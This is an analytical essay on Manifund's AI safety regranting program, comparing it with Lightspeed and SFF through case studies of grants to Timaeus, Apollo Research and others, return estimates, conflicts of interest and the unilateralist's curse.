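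Becker also came to believe that philanthropists avoided China partly for political reasons, and that effective altruists were wary of anything resembling an AI race. He checked his view with a China expert and a senior researcher, who both liked the idea. He offered $10,000 and later another $5,000, although by then he was somewhat less enthusiastic. Hubinger also contributed.

The regrants came to a quarter of what Schneider had asked for, which was enough to let him do less paid consulting but not to cover the researcher. By the spring of 2025, the newsletter had grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and has received money from Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving. If Schneider's account is right, the largest funder knew about ChinaTalk all along, and Becker's advantage was that he had time for a small request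 and didn't mind the politics.

Gleave supported SaferAI partly because, as he told Richardson, it can't take money from Open Philanthropy. He considered it one of very few AI policy groups to have made any headway in the European Union, and the only one he could think of in France. SaferAI did have other funding, probably including $325,800 from Lightspeed in 2023.

Two regrantors who supported Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, both commented on Manifund that it was having trouble getting money from the usual funders. Tallinn can't have been one of those funders, since his money had supported Lightcone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in both 2023 and 2025. The situation had changed by SFF's 2026 round, for which it lists $3,011,000 to Lightcone from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also backs Coefficient Giving.

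Similarly, Lightspeed gave the campaign group PauseAI $20,000 in 2023, and three years later SFF's round recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global. A grant that seems to be the only funding available to a project may turn out to be early funding if other donors change their minds.

A regrantor who finds a project without funding has to work out why. Other funders may never have looked at it. But if they have looked and said no, the projects still seeking money will be worse than average, a problem known as adverse selection. Neel Nanda considered this before he gave $60,000 to the Asterisk blogging fellowship, and concluded that other funders had missed it and that its lack of funding wasn't a warning sign.

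Becker's comment on ChinaTalk is the most careful attempt at this among the eight cases. He decided on an initial $10,000 after a phone call and two outside opinions. A foundation could do the same checks but would have trouble justifying the staff time for so little money.

### Recipients who already had backers

Apollo Research already had backing from larger funders when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000. Manifund estimates that Open Philanthropy and SFF had put in about $2 million by then, which makes the regrants about a seventh of the combined total. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* also records a stipend of $30,103 for Apollo's founder in July 2022, when he was still a doctoral student.

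One of the three regrantors, the Anthropic researcher Tristan Hume, did have inside knowledge. He wrote on Manifund that Hobbhahn's research during MATS had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. He also expected Apollo's London office to attract people who would struggle to get US visas. According to Manifund's *Apollo Research*, the team wanted to grow to 15–30 people by the following June.

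Apollo had several other funders. In the second half of 2023 it received $277,169 through Lightspeed and about $605,000 through SFF and its sister organization, Survival and Flourishing .Com. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a further $2,178,700, following an earlier grant in June 2023.

Abramovitch, who gave $9,999, asked why SFF and Open Philanthropy didn't pay for everything. His best guess was that they were afraid of helping to create another company that would speed up AI development, or that they wanted to save their money and let others contribute. If they were saving their money, the regrants mostly saved larger donors money. Apollo now has around forty staff, and Abramovitch was right to expect great things of it, but several other people with much more to spend also expected them.

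The WMDP benchmark is harder to classify. It uses about 3,600 questions to test whether an AI model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the project $190,000, which a doctoral student and an undergraduate used to pay expert consultants. Manifund describes the benchmark as the standard test for research on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

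This looks like an excellent use of the money, but Manifund's account doesn't name any funder that had turned the project down. Hendrycks was also close to the project, and told Manifund that this regrant was similar to one he later made to a publication of his own center. SFF had just recommended $893,000 for that center, so the benchmark probably had other ways to get funded.

Robert Long was already known too. He had a philosophy doctorate supervised by David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of consciousness, and had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But Becker had shared a house with him for a couple of months in early 2023 and knew that Long was reluctant to approach AI companies, which wouldn't have appeared in an application.

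In his brief final report on Manifund, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". It helped him finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself can be evidence of its moral status, and that paper led to further research on whether language models can introspect. Long and Perez were already working on the paper when Becker made the grant, so the money paid for time and focus on a project already under way. Long had also promised a strategy document for the field, but he doesn't mention it in the report.

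A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. The field has also gained larger donors. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund jointly issued a *Request for Proposals* that offered support for new organizations working on AI consciousness. Longview invited more applications in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026). Becker spotted the opportunity about two years before these funders called for proposals.

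Other people in the field already rated Joseph Bloom highly by the time Abramovitch found him. Bloom had applied through the Nonlinear Network, which showed each application to many funders, and Nanda had ranked him first among its applicants. Abramovitch gave half of his budget to Bloom, who he thought deserved at least $110,000.

Bloom's first project, which went slowly and which he later dropped, studied how small models trained on simple grid worlds represent their goals. He didn't think he could claim that it had advanced the field much. He switched to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a network's internal activity into concepts that people can recognize. He later released a widely used software library for this work, and he now leads research on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Abramovitch's money supported him long enough to find the better topic, but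 many funders could see Nanda's recommendation, so another might have supported him instead.

The clearest case of private knowledge on Abramovitch's page is a much less famous grant of $8,500 to a researcher named Kunvar, for computing power and a very low salary. Abramovitch knew from many conversations that Kunvar was very smart and doubted that this would be as apparent to anyone else, so he thought he was "pretty uniquely able to make this grant". He did worry that independent researchers without mentors don't have a great record. The argument for regranting depends on grants like this one, but Manifund's 2026 appeal doesn't mention it.

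### Did other funders follow?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* argues that donor chicken, which it calls "funder chicken", slows down charities' fundraising. An early donor who ends the wait can therefore help a charity more than the money alone would. But it is hard to prove that a later donor gave because a regrantor had.

Leech's survey is the clearest example, because Open Philanthropy's grantmaker is known to have found it through a Manifund post. Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 and received $26,000.

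The larger budget was meant to include a polished report for policymakers, which Open Philanthropy chose not to fund. Nobody produced the report, and the surplus went toward the 2025 edition. Nanda later had more doubts than Richardson about whether the survey had been a particularly good grant. Drawing in other donors only helps if the project is a better use of their money than what they would have funded instead.

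Bloom's case is also fairly convincing, because Abramovitch had already endorsed and half funded the project when Dylan Mavrides added $25,000. Long met his $12,000 target with $7,200 from Becker and $4,820 from small donations on the site.

The Timaeus case involves much larger sums but weaker evidence. Manifund and Hoogland both think the regrantors' public comments helped with SFF. But the team had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal on Manifund, so the comments can't have prompted the application. At most, they made SFF's evaluators more confident in a project they were already considering.

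Timaeus, Bloom and Lantern Bioworks, the tooth decay startup, got nothing in Lightspeed's first tranche but received money in the second. Manifund had announced its support for all three by about the beginning of August 2023, before Lightspeed's planned decision date. The regrants may have helped persuade Lightspeed's evaluators to fund these projects. Or the evaluators may have passed over them at first because Manifund had just funded them, and the projects got money later because Lightspeed had more to give. In that case, the regrants delayed other support instead of attracting it.

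### How much the funders' lists overlapped

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the second half of 2023 has 118 recipients. Lightspeed recommended money for 95 of them and SFF for 34, counting one paid through Survival and Flourishing .Com. Both recommended money for 11:

- Apollo Research
- Timaeus
- FAR AI
- Palisade Research
- the main MATS program
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- the Center for AI Safety
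- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences
- the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group

Orthogonal and Wytham Abbey, the conference venue, also received speculation grants, but SFF's evaluators recommended nothing for them. The other 82 Lightspeed recipients, which received 71% of its money, got nothing through SFF that round.

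Most of this gap arises because Lightspeed was open to individuals, whom SFF hadn't invited to apply, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that Lightspeed found many projects SFF had missed. Of the 38 groups Lightspeed funded, 13 (about a third) also had some form of SFF money, and Lightspeed funded about a third of SFF's recipients.

Even among groups, a zero in the SFF column doesn't mean that SFF's evaluators had overlooked or disliked a project. SFF took Lightspeed's awards into account, so it could leave out a group that already had enough money. Some groups may not have applied to SFF at all. For those that did, Lightspeed mostly changed which of Tallinn's advisers had a say in the decision. Lightspeed also made funding available to individuals, whom SFF's application rules excluded. This helped people who needed a salary, though finding them took no special talent.

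Manifund and Lightspeed overlapped more than their different methods would suggest. By the end of its first month, Manifund had reported 12 grants worth about $607,000, including some money from ordinary donors. Lightspeed later funded four of the same recipients (Apollo, Timaeus, Bloom and Lantern), which accounted for about 80% of Manifund's total.

Both groups chose some of the same projects, which is some evidence that those projects were good but also suggests that the groups were hearing about the same people. For those projects, a second program meant more money and a better chance of a quick answer, but it brought in few new people.

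Manifund was more on its own in funding the smaller projects on that list, such as $60,000 for a paper on how to define human disempowerment and $10,000 for a series of AI safety hackathons. When other funders don't join in, a regrantor's small budget may not be enough for an expensive project. Abramovitch and Hubinger gave $30,000 to a project by Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple that would use brain-computer interfaces to help steer AI models, but nobody supplied the rest of the minimum it needed. When Abramovitch asked for an update months later, the work hadn't started and the money was still in Thiergart's account. She was deciding whether to raise more, do something cheaper or return the funds.

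### What became of Lightspeed's largest new bets

Lightspeed hasn't published its own list of success stories, so the table below traces the recipients of its awards above $260,000. It excludes four awards, to FAR AI, the Legal Priorities Project and the two MATS programs, because these recipients were already established. That leaves eight individuals and young groups. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is the least certain inclusion because it may also have been established by then.

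| Recipient | Lightspeed award | SFF's 2026 round | Other later support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | none | |
| "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" | $404,200 | none under this name | |
| Palisade Research | $401,627 | $1,842,000 | |
| ALTER | $339,900 | none | at least $60,000 from SFF in 2025 |
| SaferAI | $325,800 | none | $100,000 regrant in 2025 |
| Apollo Research | $277,169 | $315,000 | $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy |
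| "Hebbar Cognition Theory" | $269,200 | none under this name | |
| James Payor | $266,000 | $207,000 | $202,000 from SFF in 2025 |

Three of the eight received money in SFF's 2026 round. Most of it came from Moskovitz, who supplied $1,360,000 of Palisade's total and nearly all of Apollo's and Payor's. If the money had come only from Tallinn, the donor behind Lightspeed, it would have shown only that he still liked his earlier choices.

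The other five haven't necessarily failed. SFF is only one funder, and a researcher who finishes a project or takes a job has no reason to apply again. Bloom, one of the clearest successes, isn't on the 2026 list either. SaferAI has carried on without SFF's 2026 money, and Time magazine featured its ratings of how well AI companies manage risk. The litigation project and Hebbar's research are the hardest to track, because neither award has a public description.

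Of the three still receiving SFF money, Apollo and Palisade were already on SFF's list in 2023, but Payor wasn't. Lightspeed funded his alignment research two years before his 2025 SFF grant. He now has support from Tallinn and Moskovitz for work on the foundations of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. He may have had other backers before 2023, but of the eight, he is the one Lightspeed most likely reached before the larger funders did.

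The smaller awards are even harder to trace, and usually only recipients who also used Manifund have left a public record. One of them, Lucy Farnik, was seeking up to $38,000 on Manifund in the summer of 2023 to study hidden goals in AI models, and Lightspeed made a $60,000 grant listed as "Farnik Interpretability". Farnik reports that all her Manifund funding went to her salary, and she describes herself as an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate in alignment.

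## How much do the best-known successes prove?

Manifund (2026) argues that a single success has already justified the cost of its whole regranting program. Four regrantors gave $143,200 to Timaeus in 2023, and three years later Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that if Timaeus had been a startup, its early investors would have earned 53 times their money.

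### The 53-fold return

Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. It calculates that this is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all sources in 2023. At that rate, the original $143,200 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund counts as its entire regranting budget to date.

The 20% is a guess. Four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute, so a head count would give Timaeus more than half the credit. But the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and Coefficient Giving may have been betting mostly on him. Irving played an important early role in training AI from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind. Manifund thinks 20% is conservative. The regrants repay the program as long as Timaeus deserves at least about 14%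 of the credit.

The $160 million isn't all guaranteed either. Resolution describes the grant as $108 million plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Counting only the $108 million makes the regrants worth $5.16 million, almost exactly break-even.

Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a startup raises money by issuing new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Manifund assumes Timaeus would have sold the same percentage every year, but it doesn't reduce its own stake to account for the later sales.

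Suppose Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year. In 2023, $599,700 would have bought 20% of an organization worth about $3 million, with Manifund holding 4.8% of the organization. Each of the three rounds from 2024 to 2026 would have cut Manifund's stake by a fifth, leaving it with about 2.4%. If $32 million bought 20% in 2026, Timaeus's part of Resolution would be worth $160 million, which matches the size of the grant only by coincidence, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million. The regrants repay the program only if each round sold less than about 12%.

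Treating all of 2023 as one funding round undervalues Manifund's regrants, because they came first. If the regrants alone had bought 20% of Timaeus before SFF's money arrived, that stake would be worth about $13 million after dilution.

| Version of the estimate | Return | Value of the regrants |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
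| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | 36-fold | $5.2 million |
| Three later rounds each sell 20% | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Guaranteed money only, with the same dilution | 18-fold | $2.6 million |
| Regrants as a separate first round, four later rounds each sell 20% | 92-fold | $13.1 million |

Reasonable people could pick any of these rows. Manifund puts every 2023 donor in the same round, so under the estimate the $455,000 that came through SFF and Lightspeed also grew 53-fold, to about $24 million. Even if the estimate is right, it gives donors no reason to prefer regranting to the S-Process.

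### What the later money measures

At the end of 2025, the same method would have valued the regrants at only about $0.8 million. Timaeus had received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving that year, together about six times what it raised in 2023. The Resolution grant multiplied the regrants' estimated value by nine, but it didn't change the research Timaeus had done with its 2023 money.

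The difference came from the merger and the new organization's planned spending. Resolution wanted to raise $100–150 million at the start, largely because it intends to automate much of its research, and running AI models on that scale is expensive. It also pays well above nonprofit norms. Coefficient Giving, which had sped up its grantmaking, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant's size mostly reflects the cost of this kind of research in 2026 and how much the funder was ready to spend.

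The grant is still some evidence that the regrantors chose well, since an informed funder looked at the people they had backed and wanted to back them too. But the grant pays for future work, and Resolution warns that all of its research bets could fail. Even if they did, the return under Manifund's method would still be 53-fold, because the method counts the $32 million the regrantors helped attract, whether or not the research succeeds.

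The team's findings from the funded work are better evidence, because they address the question the grant was meant to study. In a report on its first four months, Timaeus no longer expected all of a network's structure to form in distinct stages, but it expected enough of the important structure to form that way for developmental interpretability to be viable. The researchers were, however, judging their own idea.

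Richardson wrote in 2025 that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without Manifund. If the chance of that was 90%, the regrants deserve credit for a tenth of the $7.6 million, or about $760,000, plus whatever the earlier start was worth. That is still five times what the regrants cost, but far less than the cost of the whole program.

Manifund makes a similar estimate for Apollo Research. It thinks Apollo raised about $20 million as a company in 2026, and infers from this a tenfold return on the regrants. Investors usually hope for a profit, so their money is a sign of Apollo's commercial prospects and only indirectly a sign that its work makes AI safer.

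### When a few grants matter most

Manifund can reply that the exact multiple hardly matters. In hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little, because a few will achieve enough to justify the rest. A venture capital fund can likewise do very well even if most of its startups fail. On this view, regranting shouldn't be judged by its typical grant, and Manifund writes that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". A draft of Manifund's 2025 announcement also gives hits-based giving as a reason to let regrantors decide alone, since committees tend to avoid speculative grants.

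There are also good reasons to fund projects early. A project's first grant can determine whether it exists, while its tenth may pay for one more employee. Manifund thinks the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than a donation would be today. It also cites a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. If safety researchers have very little time at that point, starting a project three months earlier could matter a great deal. Later funders can look at a project's track record, so they don't take the same risk as the first funder.

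However, when a few grants produce most of the value, luck strongly affects which programs have a success to show. Imagine a program that funds 200 projects of equal cost, about as many as Manifund has funded. Each project has a 1% chance of returning 100 times its cost and otherwise returns nothing. On average the program breaks even, and it has an 87% chance of at least one success. A worse program, whose projects each have a 0.5% chance, loses half its money on average but still has a 63% chance of at least one success. A donor who knows only that a program has had a success can't easily tell which of the two it is.

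One of Manifund's experiments suggests that it's hard to spot successful projects early. In 2023 and 2024, people could invest in small projects for users of Manifold, Manifund's sister forecasting site, and judges later paid out $16,000 to 12 projects according to their results. The best projects had received no money from investors at the start, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. But little money was at stake, and regrantors who know their field may be better than hobbyists at spotting good projects.

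### Winners picked afterwards

The seven projects in Manifund's 2026 appeal received about $740,000 in regrants, or roughly 15% of the program's total. The appeal doesn't discuss how the other 194 projects turned out. Anyone who picks the best seven of 201 projects after a few years will get an impressive list, especially in a field where funding has grown as fast as it has in AI safety. Manifund used Claude's ranking for most of the list, but Claude also ranked the projects in hindsight, so this doesn't remove the selection bias.

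Manifund's review of 2023 highlighted six regrants, but only two of them, to Timaeus and Joseph Bloom, reappear among the successes of 2026. The largest of the six, $400,000 for Ethan Perez's alignment projects, doesn't reappear. Regrantors had already backed Robert Long, Neuronpedia, ChinaTalk and Apollo by then, but the review didn't highlight those grants. Manifund chose some of its highlights to illustrate how regranting works, so they weren't exactly predictions. Still, it seems nobody could yet tell which grants would become famous.

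Manifund has also published criticism of its own grants. Richardson's review covered three regrants that he thought were poor fits for the program, alongside three he liked. Dan Hendrycks, who had made one of the criticized regrants, objected that the project had launched only two weeks earlier and suggested that Manifund look instead at his WMDP grant, which had had time to show results. His point about timing was fair, but letting people replace doubtful cases with proven ones produces a list of only successes.

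A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus suggested a way to bring in outside judgment. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant could go back to the small funder. These repayments would create a record of successes that Manifund hadn't picked itself. But they would mostly measure how well small funders predict what large ones will like, and a regrantor who backed something the large funders never came to like would get nothing back.

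### What ordinary final reports look like

Reports from less famous recipients are more mixed. One of the six highlights from 2023 was Adam Gleave's $10,530 regrant for an introduction to singular learning theory. The recipient, Farrugia-Roberts, writes in *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory* that he recruited some co-authors and sketched an outline but never wrote the literature review, and that he considers the project a failure. Other researchers have since published three papers that partly fill the gap.

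The grant failed at its stated purpose but may still have been worth $10,530, because he did other useful work in those six weeks. He replicated an experiment on how language models learn from examples in their prompts, which became the foundation of a paper that helped test developmental interpretability, the idea Timaeus was working on. He also taught other alignment researchers to use free computing hardware from Google. His own main goal had been to fill a six-week gap between paid jobs, while Gleave had been most excited about the review. More recently, according to his Manifund profile, he has been overseeing the development of introductory material on the theory with a partner organization, Iliad.

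Lucy Farnik's report on *Discovering latent goals (mechanistic interpretability PhD salary)* is too short to support a judgment either way. She had wanted to find hidden goals inside language models. In a progress update, she explains that this proved out of reach, so she moved to easier problems that might lead there, as her proposal had said she would. In her final report, she adds only that the update was supposed to be the last one and that she had forgotten to close the project.

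In an update on Manifund, the recipients of the $60,000 regrant on human disempowerment mostly list activities: three stays in London to work with Google DeepMind researchers, a literature review, and several attempts at a formal definition, with more work to come. The update shows that they were busy and had good collaborators, but not whether any of the definitions is useful.

Timaeus also reported on the four projects it had proposed in 2024, in a close-out report posted on Manifund more than a year after the work had stopped. It left its work on evaluating AI models unpublished, partly because other researchers had independently arrived at some of the key ideas. Someone else built a detector for hidden backdoors using a closely related method. Another of the projects led to a position paper and to research that is still going on. This is a respectable result for an eighth of the money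 Timaeus had asked for. It also shows that an organization can attract $160 million, or a good part of it, while many of its individual projects produce little.

These four reports aren't a random sample, and people who write candidly about a failure may be unusual. But in most of the reports, the work changed direction after the grant. Such grants are hard to score fairly unless someone decides beforehand whether to count only the promised result or everything useful that came out of the work.

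### A study that could settle more

A better evaluation would start with the 113 projects that got regrants only before the 2025 cycle, because they have had time to produce something. Someone outside Manifund would draw a random sample of them and add the largest grants, because the random sample alone could miss most of the money.

Paid experts would then rate the original proposals and the results separately, without seeing who had funded the work, how much the recipients had raised since, or where they work now. Many experts would still recognize a Timaeus paper, but hiding these details would keep later fundraising from counting as a result. The experts would probably need to be paid, because when Manifund's sister company judged its own small projects every month, fewer staff took part each time, and the last round of judging came a month late.

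To learn what the grants changed, the study would also need to follow applicants who almost got money. If most of them did the same work anyway, with someone else's money or their own, then the regrants mattered less than their results suggest. The two recommendations that Manifund couldn't afford at the end of 2023 are ideal cases, but two is far too few. Lightspeed would be a better source, because its evaluators' curves should show which of the roughly 500 unsuccessful requests would have been funded next with a slightly larger budget. Lightcone would have to share that data, which isn't public.

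Finally, the raters would need to score another funder's grants of similar size, from the same years and for similar work. The Long-Term Future Fund is the obvious choice because it also makes many small grants to individuals. Without this comparison, regrantors could get credit for a boom that made almost everyone's 2023 grants look good.

Even this study couldn't show which funder finds more big hits. It would need about 4,700 grants from each funder to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 1% and 0.5% at the usual level of statistical significance, and Manifund has made 331. But if half of one group's projects produced something useful, compared with three quarters of the other's, about 55 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and Manifund already has twice as many.

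## What went wrong when many people could each make grants?

In 2025 Richardson reviewed six regrants for Manifund and decided that three were poor fits for the program. Those three totaled $550,000, nearly half of the roughly $1.2 million that regrantors seem to have awarded between the 2023 and 2025 rounds. He thought all three recipients did good work. But Manifund wants regrantors to find projects that other funders can't see or can't fund quickly, and these looked more like ordinary donations.

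### Three poor fits

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for its confidential benchmark. Richardson would have preferred smaller grants to more projects, and he noted that Epoch already had money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Epoch's donor list, *Support us*, also shows $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025, the month of the regrant. Aschenbrenner wrote that Epoch's other funding didn't cover the benchmark. Richardson wondered whether this was because Epoch's leaders and earlier funders considered the benchmark less valuable than the group's other work.

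He also worried about harm. A hard test with reliable scoring can help a company train a more capable model, and OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath. On Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, Aschenbrenner's only reservations were that the pilot might fail and Epoch had other funding. Chen approved the grant although he found the explanation thin. He cited Epoch's record, its fear that rivals would publish first, and the "considerable deference" that Manifund gives its AI safety regrantors.

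Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Safety & Society, an online magazine that launched as AI Frontiers. It was a project of the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety* lists him as a member of the project's team, but in his conflict-of-interest note there he mentioned only that he would advise it. He later became editor-in-chief.

Richardson argued that donors who valued the center's work could give to it directly, while donors who valued Hendrycks's judgment of other people's work got little from this regrant. Hendrycks replied that the magazine was too new to judge and that his WMDP grant was a fairer example. This addressed doubts about results but not the objection that he had picked his own project, though Richardson allowed that a big enough success might make that objection matter less.

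Adam Gleave's $100,000 for SaferAI involved no such conflict, since he knew its founder only from a couple of brief chats a year. Richardson's main concern, that inexperienced leaders were running a fast-growing organization, came largely from Gleave's own explanation on SaferAI's Manifund page. Gleave also wrote that he hadn't searched extensively for alternatives, and that the regrant used about a quarter of his budget. Richardson thought money helps a group less when it also lacks management capacity. Gleave still supported the grant, partly because SaferAI couldn't turn to Open Philanthropy.

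### Do newer regrants fit the pattern?

Chen noticed that each of the three was a large regrant, of $100,000 or more, from a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor to an established group with plenty of money. He wanted regrantors to act like a startup's first investors, and he compared these regrants to adding money to a startup that had already raised a lot.

Chen didn't make this a rule. One big bet is sometimes right, he wrote, and an established group may use extra money better than a new one. Most regrants come from one person anyway. Busy people are often busy because they are competent, and famous ones make it easier for Manifund to raise money. That last reason has little to do with the quality of the grants, and Chen didn't want to give it too much weight.

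Only four of the 146 regrants that Manifund lists for the 2025 cycle were for $100,000 or more, and they made up about a quarter of the money.

| Regrant | Recipient | Other regrantors backing it | All regrants by this person in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda, $200,000 | Forethought | 4 | 22 |
| Ethan Perez, $100,000 | Forethought | 4 | 2 |
| Richard Ngo, $100,000 | Apart Research | 3 | 3 |
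| Joel Becker, $100,000 | Lyptus Research | 0 | 11 |

None of the four has every trait on Chen's list. Lyptus had only one backer, Becker, but it was an early-stage group. Apart was established but about to run out of money. Perez's regrant comes closest, because he leads an alignment team at Anthropic, made only one other regrant, and gave to a group that was already growing. Forethought had told Manifund's regrantors that it expected to hire at least three researchers, and perhaps more with extra funding. Forethought had five backers, but that doesn't show whether it needed money from regrantors in particular.

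### Conflicts of interest

Regrantors usually know things about people that other funders don't because they have worked with them, which often also creates a conflict of interest. Manifund accepts this in its 2025 guidance, which describes Evan Hubinger's regrant to the MATS training program as less exciting than regrants to the people he mentored there, who have less money and are less visible.

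Gleave had ties to the recipients of four of his first seven regrants. In his public comments, he disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that its founder worked from an office run by Gleave's nonprofit, which might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. Another recipient was considering renting a desk in the same office, and Gleave encouraged him to consider other offices too. The other two were a former intern and a contractor. His comments include enough detail for readers to judge the conflicts, unlike Hendrycks's one sentence.

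Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS and advises several other AI safety projects, wanted more public analysis of what AI safety organizations achieve. Because such a study could assess his own work, he funded only part of one to limit his conflict of interest and leave room for other donors.

One of the sharpest complaints at the 2023 launch came from an anonymous commenter on Manifund's launch post, who objected that Rachel Weinberg, Chen's wife, had $50,000 to give away but no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that the two of them had budgets so that they could test the site as real users. Commenters suggested that $10,000 would be enough for that, but Chen thought this would pay for only about one regrant. Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad and said they had told their main donor in advance. She thought her regrants were at least better than leaving the money in a bank account.

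### Donor chicken among regrantors

Donor chicken, in which each funder waits for another to give, returned almost at once. Manifund committed only about $70,000 across six large grants in the first week after the launch, and its newsletter listed this waiting as a possible cause. Chen later recalled the same problem with Timaeus and Apollo Research. Regrantors had no doubts about either group but didn't know whose money to use.

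Regrantors with separate budgets can still wait for each other to fund a project that everyone likes, because whoever pays for it has less left for projects that only they like. Making budgets and comments public can even encourage waiting, because regrantors can see who else is interested and has money.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each afford one grant, and both value project X at 10. Their second choices differ, and each values their own at 8 and the other's at 4. If both pay for X, the second payment adds nothing. The table shows how much good Ann thinks their two grants do in total.

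| | Ben pays for X | Ben funds his favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pays for X | 10 | 14 |
| Ann funds her favorite | 18 | 12 |

Ann would most like Ben to fund X, but she would rather fund it herself than leave it unfunded. Ben is in the same position. If they can't talk and both use the same strategy, the only stable strategy is for each to pay with 20% probability. Neither can then do better by changing their own odds, but X gets nothing 64% of the time.

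In practice, regrantors can talk to each other. Manifund says its staff coordinated three regrantors to fund Apollo, and the first $310,249 in its ledger arrived as $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250. For Timaeus, Weinberg considered a contract that would pay backers a bonus if the project missed its funding target. Instead she offered to add 10% to what others gave, and Hubinger accepted. Both projects had commitments within about a month of the launch, so the waiting probably delayed them by weeks at most. Manifund needed someone to step in each time to split shared costs, which Lightspeed's refund algorithm did automatically.

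As a remedy, Chen proposes that regrantors think like investors who want to get into a good company early. But regrantors, unlike investors, don't receive shares. In its 2025 guidance, Manifund also discourages regrantors from paying for things that Open Philanthropy would fund. Open Philanthropy had given Apollo $1,535,480 for its startup costs, and Manifund now considers the Apollo regrants less exciting because they came after so much other money. A regrantor who holds back from an obviously good project may just be following the guidance.

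### The unilateralist's curse

When several grantmakers can each approve a project alone, a harmful project can get funded if just one of them misjudges it. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as more people can approve projects.

Suppose ten regrantors consider a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them approves it is

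1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The chance depends heavily on how independently the regrantors judge the project. If all ten used the same evidence and reasoning, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would be only 5%. Real regrantors are somewhere in between. A shared social network makes unfamiliar projects harder to find, but it may offer some protection against this problem by making regrantors' judgments less independent. The calculation also assumes that all ten consider the project and have money left.

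The next table shows how the risk grows with the number of regrantors and how much it falls if a project needs two approvals. Thirteen regrantors took part in 2025, and Manifund's larger plan for 2026 has 35.

| Regrantors considering the project | Chance of at least one wrong approval | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 13 | 49% | 14% |
| 35 | 83% | 53% |

Requiring two approvals would also block some good projects. If each of ten regrantors has an independent 30% chance of approving a good project, it gets at least one approval 97% of the time and at least two 85% of the time. If only one regrantor knew about a project, a second would have to take the time to learn about it, which would defeat much of the purpose of regranting.

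A rule only for large regrants would be much less burdensome. In 2023, a commenter who had worked with the LTFF praised its practice of averaging votes, and Chen agreed that voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. Manifund still described solo decisions as a strength in its 2025 announcement. But requiring a second approval for regrants of $100,000 or more would have affected only four regrants in the 2025 cycle, three of which went to projects that other regrantors also supported. The rule would also have covered all three of Richardson's poor fits.

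Another safeguard is Manifund's own review. If staff blocked half of all harmful projects, the 40% would fall to 20%. However, they mainly check legality and charitable purpose, and they defer heavily on the rest, as the Epoch approval shows. Manifund also has a question on its application form about how a project could do harm. The Timaeus team answered that its research might speed up AI development. It declined to explain how in public, but its plans included a confidential study of the risk.

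Public comments can catch mistakes only when outsiders know enough about a project. They helped little with the Epoch benchmark because secrecy made the possible harm hard to judge, and Richardson's criticism appeared after Manifund had approved the grant.

Small grants limit how much money a mistake can waste, but a cheap project can still do serious damage. Small grants also get less checking. Hobbhahn tells applicants he intends to spend less than five minutes on each grant. This may be reasonable for a student's $3,000 coding project, one of his examples, but it leaves little time to think about what could go wrong.

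Neither Manifund nor its critics seem to have identified a regrant that clearly caused harm. The 40% therefore reflects a weakness in the design and is not an estimate of how often regrants have caused harm.

In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Chen that anyone trying to influence AI should take seriously the chance that they are making things worse. He expected many people who used Chen's infrastructure to do harm, and he expected Chen to fail to build a culture that prevented it. He was talking mostly about Chen's new startup incubator, but the concern applies to any platform that makes it easier to fund AI projects.

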